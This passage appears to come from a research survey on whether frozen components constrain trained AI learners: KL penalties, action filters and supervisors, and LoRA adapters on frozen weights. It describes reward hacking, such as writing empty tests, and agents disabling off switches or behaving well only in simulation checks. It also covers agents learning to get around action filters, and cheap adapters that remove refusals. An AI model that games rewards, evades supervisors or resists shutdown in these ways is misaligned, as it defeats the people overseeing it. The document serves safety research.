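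A careful imitator should leave such probabilities in place because, in a new situation, it has no record of what the people did and can't rule much out. Cohen and colleagues study an idealised imitator called Solomonoff induction, which considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and halves a hypothesis's initial weight for each extra bit of program. For any program that predicts the people well, another makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, and from then on predicts that the people will pursue as much reward as possible. No amount of past data can separate the two programs, so the second has less weight only because it is longer.

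Samples from the imitator would almost never show this switch, but a reward-seeking learner can make it certain. The learner imitates until something unprecedented happens, then pursues reward, and is penalised for the change only once. If the extra code took 20 bits, which is unrealistically short, the switch would have a weight of about one in a million and the penalty would be about 13.9 nats, however long the learner pursued reward afterwards.

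Theorem 1 of the paper makes this precise. Once an unprecedented event has occurred, there is a policy that earns as close to the maximum reward as one likes while its total divergence from the imitator, over the rest of its life, stays below a bound. The bound depends on the length of the shortest programs for three things:

- the reward function;
- recognising the event;
- the target level of reward multiplied by the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far.

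The bound includes a small constant for the code that searches through plans. Neither the amount of training data nor the good behaviour in it appears in the bound. More data helps only because simple events stop being unprecedented once they have occurred, and the events that remain unprecedented take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so this benefit grows extremely slowly. They see a similar pattern in self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

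To conclude from the theorem that the high-reward policy is harmful, we must also assume that the reward leaves out something people care about, so that pursuing it to the limit does damage. Cohen and colleagues show that the problem isn't limited to KL divergence and would be worse with a cap on total variation distance, which compares probabilities by subtraction instead of by ratio. Only actions that maximise reward would then gain probability, even if the frozen model copied the people perfectly.

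### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model, using the version that only predicts text. The learner played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. After each reply, a sentiment classifier scored how positive the student sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the teacher's reward. The learner was a small network that added corrections to Mixtral's scores for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

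A constant penalty per nat proved hard to tune. Either it failed to restrain the learner once the learner had found a high-reward strategy, or the learner never learned anything. The researchers therefore built the network so that its total departure from the frozen model over a 256-token conversation could not exceed a fixed limit, 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others. Ten nats are enough to make certain something that the frozen model would do in one conversation out of 22,000, and 20 are enough for something it would do in one out of 485 million.

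With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies, and the student then usually did the same. An empty reply counts as neutral and scores 0.5, and a conversation has room for many of them. Most of the teacher's divergence from Mixtral came in the first few turns, because after several empty replies Mixtral itself predicts more, so continuing adds almost no divergence. The teacher also used some of its nats to switch from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more replies. The 10-nat teacher had too few nats for that switch and sent empty replies less reliably.

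Doubling the length of the conversation with the same total budget halved the average budget per token, but the teacher did not behave more normally. Empty messages were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch.

GPT-3.5-turbo, used as a judge, rated the frozen model's transcript better than the 20-nat teacher's in 88.7% of pairs and better than the 10-nat teacher's in 84.7%. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the learner moved further from the data than from the model that imitates the data, which is possible because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality.

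The experiment does not test the premise that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple because "maximise the reward" is a short instruction. Silence is simple for other reasons and happened to score well with this classifier. The researchers also discarded one 10-nat run in which the learner received too little reward, so the results show what happens when optimisation succeeds, but not how often it does. Mixtral was also a 2024-era model without safety training, for which silence was merely unusual.

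### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the penalty but changing the imitator. The new imitator keeps a set of still-plausible hypotheses about the people it imitates, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses gives it. If one hypothesis gives a driver a 90% chance of braking and 10% of swerving, and another gives 60% and 40%, the imitator gives 60% to braking and 10% to swerving. The remaining 30% is the probability that it asks a person what to do.

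If the true description of the people is in the set, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do. Any learner within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the people, and an act that the people would never commit still has zero probability. The designer can make it as likely as desired that the true description stays in the set, provided that the imitator considered it to begin with. The probability of a request for help also tends to zero, and the sum of its cubes over infinite time is finite.

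Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to build this imitator, because it has to weigh an unlimited number of hypotheses. Several separately trained models could stand in for these hypotheses, but the researchers hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might leave out the same possibility. The system would also need people on hand to answer its queries, and it could pass up good plans that no person would have tried.

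### Does the argument apply to a safety-trained model?

An ideal imitator has to give some probability to even the unlikely things people might do. Training a model to refuse has a different goal from prediction, so it can push the probability of a harmful act far below what an ideal imitator would assign. If that probability were one in 10³⁰, reward/β would have to reach 69 before the act became as likely as the alternative. Such low probabilities are the best reason to doubt that the theorem describes safety-trained models, though the protection they give depends on three further things.

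The effect depends partly on whether the developer sets a penalty per unit of divergence or caps the average divergence. Under a cap of 20 nats on the average, a learner could still commit the one-in-10³⁰ act in about 30% of episodes, because the episodes in which it behaves normally add almost nothing to the average. The network in the teacher experiment was stricter, since it subtracted each token's divergence from the remaining budget.

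The penalty also depends on how many versions of the act would earn the reward. It is large when only an exact text will do. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for texts that reward models score highly, and the best one was so unlikely that producing it in 1% of replies would have incurred a penalty of about 13 nats, for a gain in reward of roughly 0.02. But fraud doesn't require exact words. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* shows that, at the optimum, outputs with the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had under the frozen model. The learner therefore mostly commits whichever profitable version the frozen model was most likely to commit. The penalty depends on the total probability the frozen model gave to all the profitable versions, and safety training has to keep that total low in every situation.

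Finally, a model may refuse harmful requests in one situation and accept them in another. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, accepted no harmful requests without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and 76.1% under a prompt that told it to accept. The penalty compares the learner with what the frozen model would do in the same situation. Once a learner reaches a situation where the frozen model would act harmfully, it can do the same with almost no penalty, and is penalised only for any unusual steps it took to get there. This way around the penalty resembles the unprecedented event in the theorem, because in both cases the frozen model's good record no longer constrains its behaviour.

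### How far can the learner safely go?

Developers mostly adopted the penalty for a different purpose, which was to keep the learner where the reward model is accurate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this with a large "gold" reward model in place of people. Smaller reward models learned from its judgements, and a language model then trained to please one of the small ones. As the language model moved away from its frozen starting point, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

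d × (a − b × ln d),

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same relationship in methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalty. At any given divergence, the gold score was the same with the penalty as without it. The penalty only made training settle sooner, much like stopping it early. They warn that this result could depend heavily on their settings, but it suggests that the penalty limits how far a learner moves from the frozen model and does not improve the direction it moves in.

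The same number of nats also means different things under different methods. Generating about 60,000 answers and keeping the one the reward model scores highest is a departure of only 10 nats from the frozen model. Reinforcement learning departs much further for a comparable gain, partly because some of the changes it makes have nothing to do with the reward. No single limit is safe for every method, and Gao and colleagues note that a very small but well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially within a small limit.

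Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the budget should grow with the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. In their mathematical model, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the budget in nats. Beyond about ln M, a larger budget brings no further gain and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. A thousand times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 7 more nats.

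They tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For the smallest reward model, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, but ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is uncertain. The evidence that growth is slow is much stronger, since growth in proportion to M explained only 57%. Cohen and colleagues also found that more data justifies little extra freedom, although the problem they studied lies in the imitator rather than the reward.

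Allowing even a tiny KL divergence from the frozen model can be too much if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Suppose the frozen model produces outputs with a mistaken reward above t with probability 1/t², for every large t. Outputs with a mistaken reward above a million then have a probability of one in 10¹². A learner that raises this to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 to its average reward with a KL divergence of less than 0.0002 nats, while its ordinary work stays the same. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values don't become rare fast enough, a learner can always reach any average reward with almost no KL divergence and no real improvement.

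The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to be light-tailed. If the errors are light-tailed and also independent of true quality, a KL penalty allows real gains, but they think independence probably fails in practice. A reward with a maximum, such as 1 for a correct answer, rules out the heavy-tailed problem. The learner can still favour outputs that the frozen model would rarely give if the reward outweighs the penalty, as it did in the case of β = 0.05.

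### Do developers still use the penalty?

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models used a KL penalty. Since then many developers have dropped it, especially for mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model, calls removing it common practice and says that this caused neither over-optimisation nor instability. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) says the penalty was dropped because the learner and the frozen model wouldn't both fit in memory. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty but varies its strength by subject, and reports that a weak one or none can work better in mathematics. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites four works from 2025 that got better results without the penalty.

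Other papers defend the penalty. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) warns that training without any constraint often produces incoherent text. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares the penalty with a bonus for varied output and finds that only the penalty pulls the learner back toward the frozen model as it drifts.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain the disagreement. The researchers trained small models on school mathematics. When a program checked the answers, the penalty lowered a 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2% and made almost no difference to a 1.5-billion-parameter one. When another language model marked the answers, the larger model trained without the penalty learned to fool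 it, and its true accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. With the penalty, its accuracy rose to 55.5%.

It rose further, to 67.8%, with a method that has no frozen reference and instead steers training away from solutions where small changes to the learner sharply alter the reward. This may be the better choice for a developer who only wants to prevent cheating. But a developer who relied on the penalty to preserve other dispositions would lose that protection, and a higher mathematics score wouldn't reveal the loss.

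Some developers keep the penalty but change the reference model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that the KL term came to dominate training and that learning slowed, so its developers periodically replaced the frozen reference with a recent copy of the learner. Ackermann and colleagues calculate that i rounds of this have the same optimum as one round with β divided by i. If reward/β is 1.4, one round makes the one-in-a-million act only about four times as likely, but ten rounds raise its probability to 55%, even though no round departs far from the one before. After repeated resets, the penalty mostly preserves the learner's recent behaviour.

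Zhao and colleagues come closest to testing whether the penalty protects a disposition that the reward opposes. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader that accepted any test function the model wrote that ran without an error, so an empty test earned full marks. The original model never exploited this flaw. After training without a penalty, it cheated in 42% to 55% of its answers, depending on the system prompt, and a prompt that forbade cheating didn't help. With an ordinary KL penalty, it never cheated, but its accuracy under the training prompt rose only from 38.0% to 40.7%, compared with 45.4% without the penalty.

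They then rewarded the model under a system prompt that cast it as a programmer, and penalised departures from the frozen model only under its default prompt. Cheating stayed at or below 0.2% and accuracy reached 44.2%. Accuracy varied by several points between runs, so the gain in accuracy over the ordinary penalty is less certain than the fall in cheating. Still, a penalty can apparently protect a disposition even in situations where it isn't applied.

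Zhao and colleagues suspect that their version works by making cheating so rare during training that the learner is seldom rewarded for it. If that is right, the penalty preserved the model's honesty by delaying the learner's discovery that cheating is rewarded. A learner that cheated often enough to discover this would move toward the optimum, where cheating stays rare only if reward/β is too small to outweigh the low probability the frozen model gives it.

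## When does a learner work around a frozen component that can block its actions?

A frozen filter that can block or replace the learner's actions stays in place after training, unlike a penalty for departing from the frozen model. Because the filter acts last, the learner can't override it by adding a correction, but can still work around it. Whether training encourages this depends largely on how the learning algorithm treats actions that the learner proposed but the system didn't carry out.

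Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, built a model of this situation. The standard model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Langlois and Everitt add one more function,

P_A(a | π, s),

which is the probability that the system carries out action a in state s when the learner's policy is π. They call the result a Modified-Action Markov Decision Process. Suppose the policy gives three actions probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a filter forbids the first. The filter could set that probability to zero and scale the others up to 60% and 40%. The function takes the whole policy as its input, so it can also describe a supervisor who checks what the learner would do in some other state before letting it proceed.

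### Two incentives

A learner can avoid a filter's effects in two ways, and Langlois and Everitt define an incentive for each. A learning algorithm has an adversarial state incentive if it favours policies that steer toward states where the filter interferes less, for example by disabling an off switch before anyone can press it. It has an adversarial policy incentive if it favours policies that keep the filter from interfering now, such as a policy whose structure looks harmless to an overseer inspecting it.

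An algorithm that learns the same policy whatever the filter does has neither incentive. Even a learner with both incentives may have no way to act on them. If the filter forbids the same actions in every state and nothing can disable it, the learner can do no better than the best permitted policy.

### How the objective determines the incentives

The simplest objective is to maximise the total reward of an episode. Evolution strategies do this by trying many variations of a policy and moving toward those with higher totals. They don't use information about individual steps. If avoiding the filter raises the total, the search will favour policies that avoid it by either route, so this objective creates both incentives.

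Q-learning works step by step. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the reward that follows from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it moves the estimate toward

reward + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′),

where s′ is the next state and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. The filter appears nowhere in this target. If the filter replaces a dangerous action with a stop, the algorithm records a stop, so a bad result lowers the estimate for stopping and leaves the estimate for the dangerous action alone. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning settles on the policy that would be best if there were no filter. It therefore has neither incentive.

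Sarsa is a related algorithm that uses the estimate for the next action under the learner's current policy instead of the highest next estimate. With a filter, "the next action" has two possible meanings. Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the learner's own policy and reaches the same result as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that the system carries out. This lowers the value of any state in which the filter usually steps in, so the learner avoids such states. But when it picks an action within a state, it compares the options as if the system would carry out each of them, so it has the state incentive but not the policy incentive.

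An earlier explanation relied on the difference between on-policy algorithms, which evaluate the policy they are following, and off-policy algorithms, which can learn about one policy while following another. Langlois and Everitt attribute this explanation to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which found that Sarsa took account of changes to its policy and Q-learning didn't. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, since it is on-policy but ignores the filter as Q-learning does. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are also on-policy, but they differ from each other.

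The result for Q-learning assumes that the system carries out every action in every state again and again, including the forbidden ones. A perfect filter prevents this, so the learner never finds out what a forbidden action would earn, and its estimate for that action stays at its initial value.

Empirical Sarsa may never settle. In one of Langlois and Everitt's examples, the filter intervenes only when the learner's policy is certain to choose a particular action. That action looks best only while the policy might choose something else.

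### A supervisor who checks a simulation

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in an environment with three states. The learner starts in the Choice state, where it decides whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it ends up in the other. It can then complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Aborting earns −3 anywhere. Whenever the learner reaches reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in simulation, and forces an abort if the policy would exploit the flaw there.

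They trained each algorithm 100 times for 10 million steps, and each gave the same policy in all 100 runs. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the environment, leaving out random exploration:

| Algorithm | Where it goes | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
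| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

Q-learning started with the honest policy because of how the program broke ties, then switched to one that earned far less reward. A tenth of its choices during training were random, so its simulated choice was sometimes harmless, and the supervisor let it proceed on about 7% of its visits to reality. Those visits were enough for it to learn that exploiting in reality earns a reward of 3. It recorded the other visits as aborts, so they never lowered its estimate of the reward for exploiting.

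Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which is to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flawed reward in reality. But they needed orders of magnitude more data to find it. Langlois and Everitt call Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, because these learners openly try to exploit the flaw and so reveal it.

A swap test on the same frozen supervisor gives different results for different learners. Removing the supervisor makes the Q-learner switch immediately from aborting to exploiting in reality, so the supervisor was carrying the values. The learner trained by evolution strategies exploits in reality with or without the supervisor, which affects only what it does in the simulation. The Q-learner's switch also shows that a learner that ignores its filter isn't safe by itself, since it keeps proposing the forbidden act and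 depends on the filter to stop it.

### The cost of ignoring interventions

Leike and colleagues designed two small grid worlds that show why a developer may not want a learner to ignore every change to its actions. In the first, the agent walks through a corridor to a goal worth 50 points and loses a point per step. One cell in the corridor is an off switch, which has a 50% chance of freezing the agent there for the rest of the episode. The agent can disable the switch by taking a longer path over a button. In the second, a flask of whisky worth 5 points stands on the way to a gold coin worth 50. After drinking the whisky, the agent moves at random most of the time and struggles to reach the gold.

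In Langlois and Everitt's versions, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. Virtual Sarsa was somewhat unstable in the off-switch test, where individual runs switched between strategies, but the pattern fits the theory. The off switch and the whisky both change the agent's actions. Each algorithm either takes account of such changes or doesn't, and it doesn't distinguish a supervisor's intervention from damage to the agent.

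A designer can distinguish the two cases by choosing which action the program records. Q-learning ignores the change if the program records the action that the system carried out. If the program instead records the action that the learner proposed, Q-learning takes account of the change as part of how the world responds. Recording proposed actions for the whisky and executed actions for the off switch would give the right behaviour in both cases. This works only if the change depends on what the policy does in the current state, so it wouldn't work for the supervisor who checks a simulation.

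Recording the wrong action can undo the protection. Leike and colleagues found that Rainbow, a more elaborate form of Q-learning, was indifferent to the off switch only after they changed their program to record the executed action. A2C, which adjusts a policy directly, learned to press the button that disabled the switch.

### Safe interruptibility

The idea of a learner that is indifferent to interventions comes from *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper by Orseau and Armstrong. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Trips outside now earn 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended to teach it.

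Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own policy instead of an event in its environment. They call a learner safely interruptible if, however often people have interrupted it, it comes to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and ordinary Sarsa doesn't. Their "Safe Sarsa", which uses the same update as virtual Sarsa, also has it. Because the learner must still be able to explore, the proofs require the interruption button to have no effect some of the time, with its reliability rising toward 100%.

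They extend a weaker form of the result to an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. This counts against the claim that a sufficiently capable learner must resist shutdown, though only for agents built this way. They assume that the reward is correct and that only the interruptions distort it. If the reward itself favours a forbidden act, an agent that acts as though nobody will interrupt it will attempt that act.

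*Enter the Matrix* (2017) instead proposes moving an interrupted learner into a simulation where it still collects reward, so it never learns to associate interruptions with lost reward.

### Which objective does the training of language-model agents resemble?

None of these learners was a language model, so we have to infer the answer for language models from how developers train them as agents. *ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) as the de facto method. The model attempts the same task several times (eight in the paper's experiments) and receives one reward at the end of each attempt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and applies the result equally to every token the model wrote in that attempt. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of such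 methods, puts a typical agent's attempt at 10 to more than 100 turns.

*OSGuard* (2026) describes a filter for agents that operate a computer. When it blocks an action, the agent receives a short explanation and proposes something else. If GRPO trained an agent under a filter like this, it would assign credit or blame to the tokens of the blocked proposal too, and the explanation would be part of the environment. The agent would learn from what it proposed, whereas Q-learning ignores a filter because it learns from what the system carried out.

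Suppose the filter stops seven of eight attempts, which earn 0, and the eighth earns 1 by a route the filter doesn't cover. The successful attempt gets a score of about 2.5 and the others about −0.35. Training makes every token in the successful attempt more likely, including the early steps that led away from the filter and the wording of the proposal that got through. Training this way is closest to maximising the whole return, which gives the learner both incentives.

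Langlois and Everitt's test of REINFORCE, an older relative of GRPO, complicates the comparison. The policy chose between three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, and a modification favoured whichever actions the policy made least likely. Evolution strategies adapted and averaged a reward of 0.55. REINFORCE averaged −0.54, slightly less than Q-learning, and Langlois and Everitt left a precise explanation to future work. But that modification reacts to the policy's probabilities, whereas most filters for language-model agents look only at the proposed action and its context. If a learner gets credit for the actions it proposes, such a filter is part of its environment, and methods in this family do then push toward a higher total reward. A2C, another relative of GRPO, disabled the off switch, which is some further support.

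An agent may also have an incentive to get past the filter but never learn to do it. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, GRPO gets no training signal from them, so an agent that never gets past the filter by chance isn't trained to do so. If the developer adds the filter after training, the agent can't have learned during training to avoid that particular filter, but it can still react to it within a single task. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which checks an agent's tool calls with formally verified rules, measured how several models responded to denials. When told only that an action was denied, the models went on to meet the missing requirement, such as getting the user's confirmation, for 5.5% of denied actions. Adding an explanation raised this to 9.1% and reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719, so explanations mostly reduced pointless repetition.

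Newer training methods also judge individual turns. Zhong and colleagues add a frozen language model that labels each turn. A turn that violates a core requirement of the task can't earn positive credit from this part of the score, however much progress it makes. The labels weaken the learner's incentive to get past a filter but don't remove it, because the method still rewards the final outcome.

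In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) change the objective more thoroughly. They train each step on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, ignoring rewards from later steps. They prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states. In Langlois and Everitt's terms, that should remove the state incentive but leave the policy incentive, since the agent can still gain by making its present proposal look good.

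In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were trivially easy to pass. When trained with MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its code did better on good tests that it hadn't written. However, an agent trained with MONA can't learn a useful strategy if the overseer doesn't foresee its value. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for AI systems in early 2025, because they considered the risks still limited.

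### Filters that steer instead of stopping

A developer can also leave the objective alone and improve the filter. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out that refusing to act isn't always safe, for example when a car is heading for an obstacle. They trained a 1-billion-parameter language model to estimate how close the system will come to failure if it does its best to avoid failure from now on. If, by this estimate, a proposed action would make failure unavoidable, the filter replaces it with an action from a recovery policy learned at the same time.

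In a driving simulation, this recovery policy by itself reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 85.2% for a version that received the exact state of the world. As a filter for three other language models, it gave the highest success rate for each. A filter that could only block actions had fewer failures, but it did so by ending the simulation, and its success rate was no better than with no filter. The predictive filter recognised only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery policy couldn't save the car. It was also tested on keeping a shopping cart under $50, with only eight starting carts. It succeeded with seven of them, as did GPT-4o.

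The models behind these filters were fixed, so the experiments can't show what a learner would do if it trained against a filter, but the three-state environment gives some idea. If the supervisor forced the learner to complete the task instead of aborting, empirical Sarsa's expected reward in reality would be 2 instead of −3, and it would no longer hide in the simulation. But behaving well in the simulation and exploiting in reality would still earn 2.7, more than any other policy. With a useful substitute, the learner loses less reward when the filter intervenes, so it has less reason to avoid the filter, but the reward for the forbidden act is as large as before.

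### Permissions at the point of action

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that safe action can't come from dispositions in a model's weights. They say a model can learn to recognise harmful text because the harm depends on the text itself, but whether an action is harmful often depends on what the user authorised and who gave the instruction. A command to delete a user's account is the same string of characters whether an administrator ordered it or someone planted it in a web page. They cite failures of safety-trained agents, but they also cite a finding that models without such defence training kept to the least authority needed from start to finish in fewer than 15% of requests. These models tended to choose tools with broad powers because such tools often need fewer details filled in than narrow ones.

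They conclude that a separate program should hold a list of what the user has granted, check every action against it, and then permit the action, narrow it or refer it to a person. This is the old security principle of least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the powers its job requires. If the check depends only on which powers an action uses, rewording a proposal doesn't change the result, so the policy has little incentive to try.

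Li and Zhao's argument is weaker where they say that the model's input lacks the relevant information. A developer can write the user's permissions into the prompt, and a model might learn to respect them. Training wouldn't guarantee that it does, whereas a mechanical check can, so their case for the check holds even if their case against training doesn't. They also suggest that the check is a reason to remove safety training against malicious instructions, which would make safety depend heavily on the list of permissions. An agent with permission to send email can send a fraudulent one, and the check would let it through because the harm is in the email's content, not in the use of the permission.

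Li and Zhao acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to write such a list for open-ended tasks, or how permissions should pass from an agent to its sub-agents. The second gap leaves room for the state incentive, because if sub-agents hold different permissions, a planner trained on final rewards has a reason to send each job to whichever is allowed to do the most.

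## What do small adapters on frozen weights show about where values are stored?

Much of what a language model computes consists of multiplying a list of numbers x by a matrix of weights W. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves W alone and adds a second term, so that the output of the step changes from Wx to

Wx + BAx.

Training changes only A and B. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix W contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, A is 8-by-4,096 and B is 4,096-by-8, so together they have 65,536 trainable numbers, about 0.4% of the size of W. B starts as all zeros, so an untrained adapter has no effect.

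The rank limits how varied the adapter's changes can be. At rank 1, A is a single row, so Ax is one number that measures how strongly a certain pattern is present in the input. B is a single column, so the adapter adds one fixed pattern to the output, in proportion to that number. A rank-1 adapter therefore can't turn W into any other matrix, whereas unlimited corrections can turn a robot's base policy into any other policy. But the rank doesn't limit the size of the addition, so a rank-1 adapter can add far more than W does in that one direction.

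Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, including all its refusals, because the original weights never changed. In one sense, then, the frozen weights store those refusals whatever the adapter does. But we can't infer from this how the system behaves with the adapter attached, because the adapter may keep those refusals from ever occurring.

Adapters also make it harder to distinguish overriding frozen weights from working around them. At a single step, an adapter overrides the frozen output by adding its own term to it. But a model has dozens of layers, each working on the output of the one before, so a frozen matrix in a late layer receives input that adapters in earlier layers have already altered. The matrix applies the same computation to that input as it did before the adapters were added, which means the earlier adapters have worked around it.

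### Removing refusals

*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) provides an early measurement of how little it takes to undo safety training. The original model, which Meta had trained extensively to be safe, refused 95% of 783 harmful requests. With an adapter that cost less than $200 to make, it refused 0.6% of them, and 5 of a second set of 520 requests. Its scores on two general tests of ability each rose by a point.

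The adapter also removed most refusals to breach copyright, although its training hadn't covered copyright. It seems to have turned off something general rather than learned new answers one request at a time. An adapter is far too small to hold all the knowledge in the harmful answers, so that knowledge must have come mostly from the frozen weights, while the adapter determined whether the model would use it.

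Training on harmless data can have a similar effect, though less reliably. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained an adapter for Llama-2-7B-Chat on about 50,000 ordinary instructions. The share of harmful requests the model answered without a refusal rose from 3.0% to 86.7%. That figure probably overstates the harm, because it includes any reply that lacks a refusal phrase. When GPT-4 rated the replies for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, the average rose only from 1.06 to 2.25, compared with 4.66 for an adapter trained on harmful examples.

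The newer Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost only about 3 points from the same harmless data, unless the researchers trained it so aggressively that it also became less useful. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) found the effect of harmless data too inconsistent to study on its own, so they mixed in a small share of unsafe examples. The share of harmful requests that the models didn't refuse then rose from 2.7% to 60.6% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 2.5% to 48.9% for Gemma-3-4B. Both models became better at following detailed instructions.

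Harmless training can affect a model's refusals, which is surprising because only a few directions among its billions of weights matter for safety. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that the first updates miss those directions, but that the curvature of the training objective then bends later updates toward them. If that is right, a developer who inspected only the start of training would be falsely reassured. It would also mean that a model can lose a disposition without being rewarded for dropping it. Training on ordinary instructions doesn't penalise refusing to help with a crime, but it gives the model no reason to keep refusing.

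### Freezing the weights that matter for refusal

If refusals depend on a small set of weights, a developer might hold those fixed and let the rest learn. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, tried this on Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each weight, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change the model's refusals of harmful requests and its behaviour on ordinary tasks. They then picked out the weights that mattered for refusals but not for ordinary tasks.

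Removing fewer than 3% of the weights in this way raised the attack success rate from about zero to over 90%, while average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before. Accuracy fell to about 35% when Wei and colleagues removed the weights that mattered most for refusals without sparing the ones that ordinary tasks also needed.

They then froze the weights that ranked highest for safety and trained the remainder on 10, 50 or 100 harmless examples. Attack success came out as follows:

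| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped only against the smallest amount of training. This test is stricter than LoRA in one respect. LoRA leaves W unchanged but adds BA to it, so every entry in the matrix the model actually uses can change. Here, the chosen weights kept their values in that matrix, and the refusals mostly disappeared anyway. These weights are therefore necessary for refusal but not sufficient. Wei and colleagues suggest that training opens new pathways that bypass the old mechanism, but they didn't trace such a pathway, and they tested freezing on only one model.

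Other researchers have had more success with freezing. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) cites four studies that fix safety-critical parameters during training. It describes the approach as effective at maintaining baseline safety, but notes that it limits how far the model can adapt. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) mentions SPPFT, a method that freezes a run of middle layers and trains everything else, alongside the negative result from Wei and colleagues.

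The two results may be compatible. Wei and colleagues froze individual weights scattered through the network, so almost every frozen weight had trainable neighbours in the same matrix that could offset it. If the developer freezes whole layers, no weights inside them can change to compensate, although earlier layers can still change their input and later layers can stop using their output. Freezing also reduced adaptability, so, like a cap on a robot's corrections, it probably protects a disposition to the extent that it stops the learner from doing other things too.

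### Where the refusals are

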